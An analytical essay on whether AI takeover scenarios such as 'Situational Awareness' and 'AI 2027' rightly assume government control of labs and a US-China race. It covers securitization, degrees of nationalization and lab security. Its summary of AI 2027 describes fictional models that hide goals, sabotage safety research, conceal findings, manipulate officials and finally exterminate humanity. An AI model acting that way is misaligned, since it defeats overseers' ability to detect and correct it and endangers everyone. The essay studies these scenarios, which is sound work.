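# Government Control of AI Labs and a Race with China as Assumptions in AI Takeover Scenarios

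## The two assumptions and the terms needed to judge them

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. Takeover scenarios usually start inside a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of the most widely read scenarios, Leopold Aschenbrenner's book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025), also give governments a leading part. *Situational Awareness* covers the state's role in its chapter "IV. The Project". Both scenarios rest on the assumptions that governments will take charge of the leading labs or closely direct them, and that the United States and China will race to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. These assumptions are forecasts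 about how states behave, so what states have done in the past and are doing now can count for or against them.

### An argued forecast and a dated story

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might keep control of AI smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He says he had asked outsiders to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. Alongside the 165-page essay, he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do knowledge work at or above the human level. He therefore has a financial interest in readers taking his dates seriously. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected early on that those dates rest on assumptions that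 need more scrutiny.

The essay argues from premises about how strong AI will become to a forecast of what Washington will do once officials notice. Aschenbrenner expects some form of government programme, which he calls The Project, by 2027 or 2028. He describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", but he also writes that The Project is the only sane option, so an official could read the chapter as a prediction or as advice.

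*AI 2027* tells its story month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote its content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. Its leading labs, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China, are fictional. In the "race" ending, a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, a small committee of company leaders and officials holds power over humanity's future. The AI Futures Project says it aimed for predictive accuracy, and it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In November 2025 the authors added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

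A story is harder to test than an argument because the writers choose each event and leave the premises unstated. AI 2027 helps by describing its account up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, since that part mostly extends existing trends. Nearly every step by which the American government gains control over OpenBrain comes after that point.

The best-documented reader in government is Vice President JD Vance, who told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read the scenario. Rodriguez and Cox count him among millions of readers in their introduction to the same team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, congressional staff have also played through the opening situation in the team's four-hour exercise. There is less public evidence that people in government read Aschenbrenner's essay. *America's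 Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how a national programme might work, links to the essay in its opening pages, next to a post by Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, who held no office at the time. None of this shows that anyone in power changed a decision because of either text.

### Four claims that can come apart

Both texts run together four claims:

1. States will come to treat frontier AI as a matter of survival.
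2. They will therefore own the labs or direct what the labs do.
3. The United States and China will race to superintelligence.
4. This will put powerful AI into military hands early, before anyone can verify what goals it pursues.

The word "therefore" is too strong, because a government that fears for its survival has options other than taking over its labs. It can also ban the dangerous work, deny chips to its rivals or sign a treaty. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, the United States and China take the danger seriously enough to agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040. The stakes are as high as in the earlier scenario, but the two countries do not race to build superintelligence.

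State control does not require a threat to survival. The US government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009 to rescue a failing carmaker. State control does not require a race either. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) describes a hypothetical biotech start-up whose AI model makes lethal viruses easy to design. To stop the technology, the government takes full control of the firm by buying it and moving its staff into a federal agency, and it forbids everyone else to do similar research.

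Countries can also race while their labs stay private, if each government subsidizes its own companies and otherwise leaves them alone. Armed forces can buy AI as they buy other software. In *AI 2027*, the Department of Defense starts to expand its direct contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, months before anyone in the cabinet raises nationalization. But a state that had seized a lab might keep the lab's models out of its armed forces for fear of what the models would do there.

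Separating the claims changes how much a reader should believe them as a whole. Someone who gave each of the four claims a 70 percent chance, and took them to be independent, would give all four together about a 24 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The claims are not independent, because a government that fears for its survival is more likely to race and to arm. The joint probability should therefore be higher than 24 percent, but it cannot exceed the 70 percent given to each claim. Evidence for one claim also may not support another equally well. A large Pentagon contract supports the claim about military use but is weak evidence of a race.

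### Securitization: how an issue becomes a matter of survival

Officials call many things vital, so we need a test for when a state really treats something as a matter of survival. International relations scholars usually take this test from the Copenhagen School, the group around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. Its central text, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, 1998), uses "securitization" to mean presenting a matter as a threat to survival and getting that claim accepted, so that measures outside normal politics become permissible.

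The process has four parts. A securitizing actor makes a claim. The claim names a "referent object" that must survive, which may be a state, a people or a way of life. An audience accepts the claim. An extraordinary measure follows, which the usual rules would not have allowed. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares the claim to a bet, a promise or the naming of a ship, where saying the words performs the act. But if the audience refuses the claim, the actor has made only a "securitizing move", and E-International Relations counts the attempt as a failure. Stritzel (2007) cautions that the school had only begun to turn this idea into a full theory of security, and its users still have to decide who counts as the audience and how unusual a measure must be.

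The American controls on chip exports illustrate the parts. In 2022 the Biden administration, as securitizing actor, began to restrict China's access to the advanced chips that train AI models. The referent object was the security of the United States against Chinese cyber operations and a Chinese military strengthened by AI. The audience was policymakers in Washington. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, finds a bipartisan consensus there that China is the chief challenge to the United States, visible in the national security strategies of the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. The controls stopped private firms from selling a product with mostly civilian uses to a large trading partner in peacetime. It is debatable whether this was an extraordinary measure, since Washington had used export controls under ordinary law for decades. Seizing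 a lab would be a much clearer example of one.

Elsewhere, the audience has not clearly been persuaded. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes Washington's attempt to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. European firms have their own commercial experience with Chinese suppliers, and Max regards the outcome as uncertain.

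Securitization theory explains how a threat gains acceptance and leaves open whether the threat is real, so calling a threat "securitized" does not mean it is exaggerated. He and Heeks note that one group of writers criticizes cold-war talk about AI but accepts that some of the security concerns behind it are genuine.

Two governments could both treat AI as a matter of survival and draw opposite conclusions about racing, depending on the referent object, meaning what they see as in danger. If it is the nation, a rival's progress is the threat and speeding up looks like the remedy. A danger to all of humanity makes the rival a possible partner instead. Scholars call this second framing macrosecuritization, and the political scientist Nathan Sears has studied why it so often fails.

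### From reporting duties to seizure

"Nationalization" is too imprecise a word for what the scenarios describe. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes this point about the US Department of War's confrontation with Anthropic in early 2026 over military use of AI, which drew public attention to the question of state control. Cheng and Katzke, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, provide the fullest list of alternatives, with thirteen sets of policy levers that each range from light to heavy. They predict that Washington will use them one after another as its security concerns grow. The steps below condense their list, with examples mostly from other industries.

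| Step | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Must the lab tell officials what it is building, while keeping every decision? | Banks' reports of suspicious activity |
| Contracts | Could the lab turn the work down and lose only money? | Palantir's government work |
| Security rules | Can officials decide who works on the models and how the lab guards them? | Clearances at defence contractors |
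| Release approval | Can an official stop a finished model from reaching customers? | Licensing of new drugs |
| Directed priorities | Can the state make the lab do work it would otherwise refuse? | War Industries Board, First World War |
| Equity stake | Does the state hold shares, and do they carry a vote or a veto? | "Golden shares" in privatized firms |
| Buyout or seizure | Can the government dismiss the chief executive and give the orders itself? | Conrail, 1976 |

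Soft nationalization means that a company stays private while the state gains control over its security, releases, customers or priorities. By this definition, it begins with binding security rules. Reporting duties and voluntary contracts don't count, because otherwise most of American industry would qualify. A reader objected that the paper applied the term too broadly to weaker forms of control like these, and the authors agreed that it fits many of the monitoring levers badly. Hard nationalization begins when the state takes ownership or formal command.

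The table is ordered only roughly by severity, because ownership and control differ. A government with a tenth of the shares and no veto may have less control over a lab than one that owns nothing but must approve every release. Looking at each step in isolation can also mislead. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) makes this criticism of commentary on the Trump administration's interventions in business in general, and sees those interventions as one evolving pattern of state behaviour.

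Cheng and Katzke think full nationalization is unlikely because the parent companies of several labs were each worth over a trillion dollars when they wrote, AI teams are closely integrated with the rest of those businesses, and American policymakers tend to credit competition for their country's lead. They argue that lighter forms of control would meet most security needs at lower cost. They present this as a correction of Aschenbrenner, but they disagree with him less than that suggests. He writes that The Project, the national effort he predicts, need not involve literal nationalization and might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. They do doubt his prediction that the labs will merge, more or less voluntarily, into this one effort and that the core researchers will move to a secure site. Like him, Cheng and Katzke assume that Washington will act to protect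 its technological superiority, so their paper bears on the form of control but is not independent evidence that control is coming.

*AI 2027* puts China and the United States at different points on the range. The Chinese leadership begins to nationalize AI research in mid-2026. The American president reads a memo with options up to full nationalization, but chooses to tighten the security terms in OpenBrain's defence contract. OpenBrain's staff then need security clearances. By August 2027 the White House also has a contingency plan to give OpenBrain other companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In the slowdown ending, the US government centralizes computing power and combines the leading American projects to give OpenBrain more resources.

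### Races, rivalries and decisive leads

In ordinary commercial rivalry, firms compete for customers with no fixed end point. Second place still earns money, and a firm that loses one year can win the next. In a technology race, the contestants hurry because they believe that whoever gets there first gains something lasting. A useful test is whether they would slow down if the rival disappeared. An arms race is narrower still, because it takes place between states that build up military power in response to each other. A state may enter one with purely defensive aims, but its rival cannot be sure of those aims and arms as a precaution, which leaves both less safe. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes this problem, usually called the security dilemma.

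Writers on AI often blur the difference between competition and an arms race. In the AI Futures Project's story, OpenBrain is trying to win "twin arms races" against China and its American competitors, although nobody expects the American companies to fight each other. He and Heeks distinguish the terms by their effects. "AI race" and "AI competition" can describe a contest over products and prestige, whereas "arms race" and "cold war" present the other state as an external threat that calls for exceptional measures. They draw on 62 academic publications, found by searching for "AI cold war", and selected policy documents. These sources are good evidence of how people talk, but they cannot settle whether either government is building faster because of the other.

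Race framing describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. It requires a prize that only the winner gets, which in both texts is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of only months could decide a war. The AI Futures Project expects the leading country to gain such an advantage by default, leaving the other to choose between war, a deal and what amounts to surrender.

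A lead of a few months can matter this much only if AI speeds up AI research. By August 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's systems make its algorithmic progress 25 times faster, and China is two months behind. Two months at that pace equal 50 months of unaided work, a little over four years. The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of current AI progress, and not to the supply of chips. A country must also turn better algorithms into weapons, defences or hacking tools before it can dominate others, and the multiplier does not measure how fast factories and armies can do this. Without such an acceleration in research, a two-month lead represents only two months of ordinary work, and a government that far behind has much less reason to fear coming second.

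## The argument that governments will take charge

Aschenbrenner's case for The Project, which he makes in two chapters of *Situational Awareness*, starts from that acceleration. He argues that no government that understands what it means will leave the work to a start-up. *The Free World Must Prevail* covers what is at stake with China, and *The Project* covers what he expects Washington to do about it.

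### From a scare to a national programme

The sequence begins when officials can no longer ignore AI. In 2024, he expected that by about 2025 or 2026 AI would earn the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would widely automate software engineering and other office work. Scientists and executives who had doubted that AGI was close would change their minds as results came in.

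In this scenario, a scare then occurs, which might be a model helping a novice make a bioweapon, a model hacking critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials start to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. Such a project exists by 2027 or 2028, the intelligence explosion follows in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

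Aschenbrenner compares this sudden turn to the response to the Covid pandemic. In early March 2020 few people in power took the virus seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. He also cites the atomic bomb, but more than two years passed between Einstein's letter to the president in 1939 and the start of a full-scale effort in December 1941. If a similar delay followed an alarm in 2027, The Project would start in 2029, after the date he gives.

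He leaves its legal form open but thinks the Boeing or Lockheed Martin model more likely than literal nationalization. Defence contracts could bind the labs, the cloud companies and the government into a joint venture, or the labs could "voluntarily" agree to merge, much as they made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would fund the work, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies might join. Once the danger had passed, companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it moved from bombers to the 707 airliner. This arrangement is at least soft nationalization on the previous section's scale, since officials would decide who works on the models and what the work is for.

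### Why he thinks a start-up cannot stay in charge

His strongest reason for expecting governments to take charge is security. He thinks China can compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing from it. Over the previous decade, China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and its factories can make chips that he considers good enough for very large training runs. America's advantage is in algorithms, and he guesses that within a few years this could matter as much as having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But a spy could pass on the main ideas in an hour's phone call. A thief could also take a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and skip the training. Keeping out a top intelligence service would require strict vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres, and he doubts any private company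 could manage this without the government.

*America's Superintelligence Project* contains the fullest evidence for this worry. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces operators. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws that together would have let someone steal the weights of the company's most valuable model. He said managers and security staff had been warned about both but left them unfixed for months. Special forces veterans who toured a $2 billion data centre judged that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable it, and the facility's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months.

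Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and heavy redactions prevent outsiders from checking the worst claims. The Harrises rely on a former defence official's judgement, rather than a list of break-ins, when they write that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. They also cite some public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. The evidence makes weak security at the labs very plausible, but gives less indication of how much China has stolen.

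The government also doesn't need to run the labs to fix their weak security. The Harrises want it to brief labs on threats, improve background checks and pay for prototype data centres that former special operators would try to break into. Officials could do all of this without a national project, while the labs stayed independent. A national project would also inherit some of the labs' weaknesses, because government control wouldn't change who made the equipment. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 percent of the world's server management chips, and many of the electrical components in American data centres, including transformers, come from China.

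Aschenbrenner also worries about who would give a superintelligence its orders. Once AI has replaced most of a lab's staff, he writes, a chief executive could plausibly overthrow the government without any employee's help. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries, but he says the labs' own special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He seems to mean OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

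The Harrises share this fear but are less confident that government control would resolve it. They think the checks and balances of American democracy "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", and that a political appointee who happened to oversee the project could end up with more power than any leader in history. They want new checks in place before the technology exists, such as independent sign-offs for major decisions and direct contact between overseers and researchers. If they are right, the state could lawfully take command from a company, but existing law would not be enough to restrain whoever then held it.

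Another reason for government control is that it could let a country use its lead to work on safety. Suppose that tests suggest the next system might not obey, and researchers want six months to investigate. A country two years ahead could wait and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably press on. Competing American labs have the same problem with one another, and merging them would remove it. Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation is too slow when the facts change every week. But a government with a two-year lead could also choose to keep racing, and he admits that he is "not confident" a government project would handle such decisions well.

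Aschenbrenner's military argument is that superintelligence will make the entire American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, so the armed forces would have to rebuild around it within years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He also thinks a lead of a couple of years might let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, perhaps by using swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles and better sensors to find submarines. These are sketches of weapons that nobody has built, and his case that the lab must be "integrally a defense project" depends heavily on them.

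Lastly, somebody has to stop other countries and terrorists from building superintelligence of their own. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty during a close race "fanciful". He argues that Cold War arms control could work because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little. With AI, a country that cheated and got a few months ahead could win outright. He therefore wants the United States to secure its lead first and then offer China a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of AI and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept safety rules and limits on its own projects. The United States would back the deal with military power. No company can offer or enforce such terms, but a government could do both without running the lab that built the technology.

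### The call for a Manhattan Project

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something similar. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch would gain authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which moves orders to the front of suppliers' queues. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. Its definition of AGI requires beating the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence.

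Despite its name, the programme is closer to procurement than to state command. Commissioner Michael Kuiken explained in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contractors. Asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks to confront, but said he would rather see the American government have this capability than the Chinese one. His answer leaves open whether either government could control AGI.

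The Commission's key findings on AI describe rapid Chinese progress but mention no Chinese programme to build AGI. They put the United States ahead in models, computing power and, together with its allies, advanced chips. Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. This may be a sensible reason to take precautions, but it would apply equally whether or not China was racing. The Commission can only advise, and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg writes in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* that the Commission generally takes a hard line on China and that its recommendations often lead to no action.

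Similar thinking has appeared in military publications. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, calls on the "Free World" to win the AGI race and on the military profession to advise policymakers about it. The military could give such advice while the labs stayed private. Some lab staff wanted to go further even before Aschenbrenner published. While the Harrises were working on an earlier report, published in March 2024, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside during a lab tour and asked the pair to recommend nationalization.

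### Prediction or advice

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive, and parts of it are. He predicts dates, a merger of the labs, trillions of dollars from Congress and a move to a secure site, all of which events can refute. He also recommends locking down the labs at once, building the data centres in America, putting the labs to work for the military and the intelligence agencies, and starting the government project early.

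Aschenbrenner presents most of his reasons for the project as things that "we will need" the government to do, but a need predicts action only if officials recognize it and can meet it. He expects Washington to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". To get from the need to the forecast, he assumes that officials who come to share his view of AI will also share his conclusion. His evidence is that most of his friends in San Francisco find it obvious once they think about it, but his friends are not representative of Congress. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the essay's forecasts that give dates more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, whose decisions are less predictable.

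The Biden administration offers a partial test of this argument. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key members of the administration grew concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT. Three ideas became popular in policy circles: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to reach it would gain lasting dominance. These are nearly Aschenbrenner's premises. The administration's strategy was to stop China from reaching AGI first, but it left the labs in private hands. Aschenbrenner could reply that the systems of 2023 and 2024 were not yet frightening enough. That may be true, but it also means that belief in the premises was not enough to make the government take charge.

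His wording also makes the forecast easy to satisfy. He predicts a government project "in some form", and a generous reader could count a handful of large defence contracts as one. A fairer test would use the details he supplies and check whether, by the end of 2028, officials rank above the chief executives in the chain of command, the core researchers work at a secure site, and the leading labs have pooled their efforts. Critics charge that texts like his push governments toward what they predict, so even if the forecast passed this test, it would be hard to tell how much of the outcome he had helped to cause rather than simply foreseen.

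### Does importance lead to control?

Kannegieter objects that the case for drastic action depends on short timelines. In 2024 he cited a survey in which AI researchers estimated that the chance of automating complex work such as AI research would not reach 50% until 2060. He argues that even a decade's delay would change the right policy, because governments would have time to develop safety methods and build trust with rivals. They would then have less reason to nationalize labs or shut out foreign researchers, either of which could stifle the work needed to make AI safe.

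Some of his technical evidence is now out of date. To show that language models could not reason, he pointed to ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best AI score was 43 percent and people averaged 84. In December 2024, four months after he wrote, the test's organizers announced that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent when it used far more computing power. These scores remove one of his grounds for expecting a long wait, though they do not establish that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. His policy argument, that a government will feel entitled to do more the less time it believes it has, still stands because it is conditional.

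Even on a short timeline, a lead has to last long enough to be useful. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that one country can break away only if it makes a breakthrough it can defend, which may not be possible. Gwern, in *Winning Arms Races*, asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could hack Chinese AI projects, seek approval for air strikes, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy faster growth until China caught up. Aschenbrenner's plan is to offer China a deal, but China has a strong reason to accept only if it expects to stay behind or believes the United States would use force. If neither is true, the government would be taking over an industry to gain a lead it did not know how to use.

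Governments also rely on vital technologies that private companies make or operate. The United States buys its bombers from private companies and licenses private owners of nuclear reactors. During the pandemic that Aschenbrenner takes as his model, it bought vaccines from firms that stayed private. It can also try to slow a rival's progress. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), from the same Commission that had called for a Manhattan Project, proposes bringing the offices responsible for export controls and sanctions into a single agency. That agency would try to keep technology out of Chinese hands and would not need to manage any American labs.

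Aschenbrenner's examples support different arrangements between companies and the government. Boeing builds military aircraft and the air force flies them. Companies help to make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a complete one. Which example fits depends on whether building a superintelligence can be separated from using it. Boeing cannot fight a war with the bombers on its production line, because it has no crews or bombs. A lab that has trained a superintelligence could use it the same day on its own computers to break into networks or design the next model. If the government waited to buy the finished product, the company would already have the weapon. That gives officials a reason to control some of what the lab does, though not necessarily to run it. They could guard the weights and require government approval before anyone used a new model,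 even internally, and leave the research to the company.

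## How racing and military use lead to takeover in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain remains a private company and does the research, while US officials help guard its model weights and sit on the committee that decides whether it may keep using its newest model. In one of the two endings, the committee allows this, and the model's successors kill everyone. The scenario is detailed enough to check which steps depend on a state, which depend on China, and which could happen without either.

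### From a stolen model to a committee vote

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader distrusts software companies, but hawks in the party persuade him to order the country's AI labs to share their research. Over the next year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, and most new chips go to a guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power station. Pooling chips doesn't give China better algorithms, so its intelligence services plan to steal OpenBrain's model.

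By January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of its algorithmic research, but the company keeps the model from the public. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in the scenario's footnotes that 200 company staff and 50 officials know what it can do, and that some of the staff are Chinese spies. In February, the company shows the model to the National Security Council and the Pentagon, where officials are most interested in its ability to hack. China then steals it in less than two hours by using an insider's credentials to copy about 4 percent of the model file from each of 25 servers.

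After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. The president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because the Chinese zone has cut its outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. In May, some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their places on the project because of the new security clearances. OpenBrain also sidelines or fires staff who sympathize with AI safety, for fear that they will talk to outsiders, so the effort to stop spying removes some of the people most likely to object to what the company does next.

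Meanwhile, the models become harder to supervise. Earlier models reasoned in text that people could read, but from March, Agent-3 passes its internal numbers directly from one step of reasoning to the next. A single word-piece from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000), and AI 2027 estimates that the new method could carry over a thousand times more. To learn what the model was thinking, researchers then have to ask it.

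By September Agent-4 produces a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its training rewarded success at tasks, and the company can check its honesty only in narrow areas, so it develops goals of its own and learns to hide them. It plans to design its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of following the company's written rules. The older Agent-3 notices that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, which would make sense if the copies without noise were sabotaging the work. Tools that read the model's internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. This evidence is circumstantial. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

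In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when employees protest. The committee must then decide whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4. The company leaders and senior defence officials involved would lose considerable power if the research slowed.

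### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4.

In November DeepCent falls three months behind. China's leader fears that American AI could topple his government, and his experts have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while the US is winning, and the president agrees. The argument against stopping in September was that China was close, but by November it is that China is falling behind. If both a narrow lead and a growing one count as reasons to continue, a longer lead will not by itself produce more caution.

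Agent-5 gains its place in government by being useful. By December 2027, senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult it, and most people with access talk to it for hours a day. It slants its advice and trades favours. AI 2027 avoids assuming that Agent-5 can persuade anyone of anything, and suggests the story would still work if it were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. AI 2027 describes that month as probably the last in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control.

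Large-scale military use follows in 2028, when Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons and promises a defence within months. The commanders overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. China's AI makes the same case in Beijing. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that the armed forces might get, for example, undersea drones that follow nuclear submarines and an AI strategist that beats every human in war games. Both governments waive regulations in special economic zones, where AI tells human workers how to build robot factories. By the end of the year the factories make a million robots a month. AI 2027 models this build-up on the conversion of car plants to aircraft and tank production in the Second World War, which it assumes superintelligence could repeat about five times faster.

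In 2029 the two countries agree to stop their arms build-up and to each replace their AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. But the existing AIs design it, and they give it their own goals because they would rather share the world than fight each other. Once it is running, no rival AI remains to expose or oppose it. In mid-2030, when the robot economy needs the land that people live on, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons and uses drones to kill the survivors.

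### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate copies from each other and ask them the same questions about past research. Their answers contradict one another, and the team discovers that Agent-4 has been hiding findings that could help people understand its goals. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but it cannot plot without people noticing. By January 2028 the team has used it to develop Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

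This takes away OpenBrain's lead, and Washington uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to protect the company. The president first bargains with the heads of the other American labs, who accept what AI 2027 calls "a form of soft nationalization" in exchange for a place in the joint project. He then effectively shuts down the AGI work of the five trailing companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. In the scenario, the chief executives accept token payments and nobody sues, though Kokotajlo and Lifland concede in the footnotes that resistance from the executives would make the consolidation "a huge political and legal nightmare".

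The race continues in this ending too. China asks for a mutual slowdown in December 2027, and engineers have ideas for verifying one, but neither government trusts the other enough to sign. In February 2028 the president chooses to defeat China instead of seeking a compromise. Both countries build robot armies and let AI guide their negotiations. China's AI is misaligned and secretly offers the American AI a deal that would betray China. The American AI reports the offer to the White House, and the two systems design a successor to enforce the deal. By 2030 a bloodless coup has brought elections to China, and the United States dominates a world government. The Oversight Committee, by now 10 to 20 executives and officials including the president, holds the real power. AI 2027 leaves open whether its members give that power up.

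Both endings contain a race, a robot army and a treaty written by AIs. Humanity survives in the second because the stronger AI is loyal to the people who run it. AI 2027 presents racing as dangerous mainly because it leads people to skip the work that would reveal or fix a misaligned model. Military use increases what such a model can do afterwards.

The American government does not nationalize AI labs outright in either ending. It works through contracts, a joint committee and a negotiated use of the DPA, and OpenBrain remains a company with shareholders. In early 2028 its shares are so valuable that Kokotajlo and Lifland think a fraction of a percent of them could pay for the factories it needs. In *Situational Awareness*, a government project is meant partly to avert an AI takeover by using some of a secure lead to work on safety. The government in the race ending of *AI 2027* has a three-month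 lead but uses none of it for that purpose.

### Why the authors included governments and China

The AI Futures Project says it wrote the scenario forward from the present, one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending. The team then discarded the first version and started again. It wrote the race ending first because that outcome seemed most plausible, and later tried to reach a more hopeful one, the slowdown ending, from roughly the same premises. On this account, the scenario includes China and the White House because the team expected them to be involved, not because a takeover would be impossible without them.

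China matters in AI 2027 because the paper predicts that the leading country in AI will gain a decisive advantage. AI 2027 also argues that no American AI project was on track to be secure against a foreign intelligence service by 2027, so stealing a model is the natural move for a country short of chips.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give the White House so much influence for a more practical reason. Once OpenBrain has Agent-2, the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now", so the company wants to stay on good terms with it. They regard Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to intervene. The White House can also help the company with security, cut red tape, override state laws and perhaps hold back competitors, so state control grows partly because OpenBrain stands to gain from it. When the government tightens its hold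 in October 2027, it is motivated by fear of misalignment, fear of the company's power and ordinary concerns such as lost jobs, not by China.

AI 2027 presents the legal form with less confidence. It has the Pentagon use an "Other Transaction" agreement, a flexible contract outside the usual procurement rules, and says this choice was made for concreteness.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also deny that AI 2027 is a recommendation. They write that they are "emphatically" not mixing prediction with advice to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, as some people do. They prefer slowing down to racing, but they reject many of the choices in both endings and promised separate policy proposals. Those proposals appear to be the plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. The plan recommends a deal among all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, and would stretch the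 development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### Which steps need a state or a rival country

In the table below, "state direction" covers any decision that only a government can make, including putting AI into its armed forces. A step counts as needing a foreign rival only if a domestic competitor could not play the same part. AI 2027 does not sort its plot this way, so the last column is an interpretation.

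| Step | What drives it in the story | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| China pools its researchers and chips | Beijing's fear of the American lead | Both |
| OpenBrain automates AI research | Rivalry with China and with American companies | Neither |
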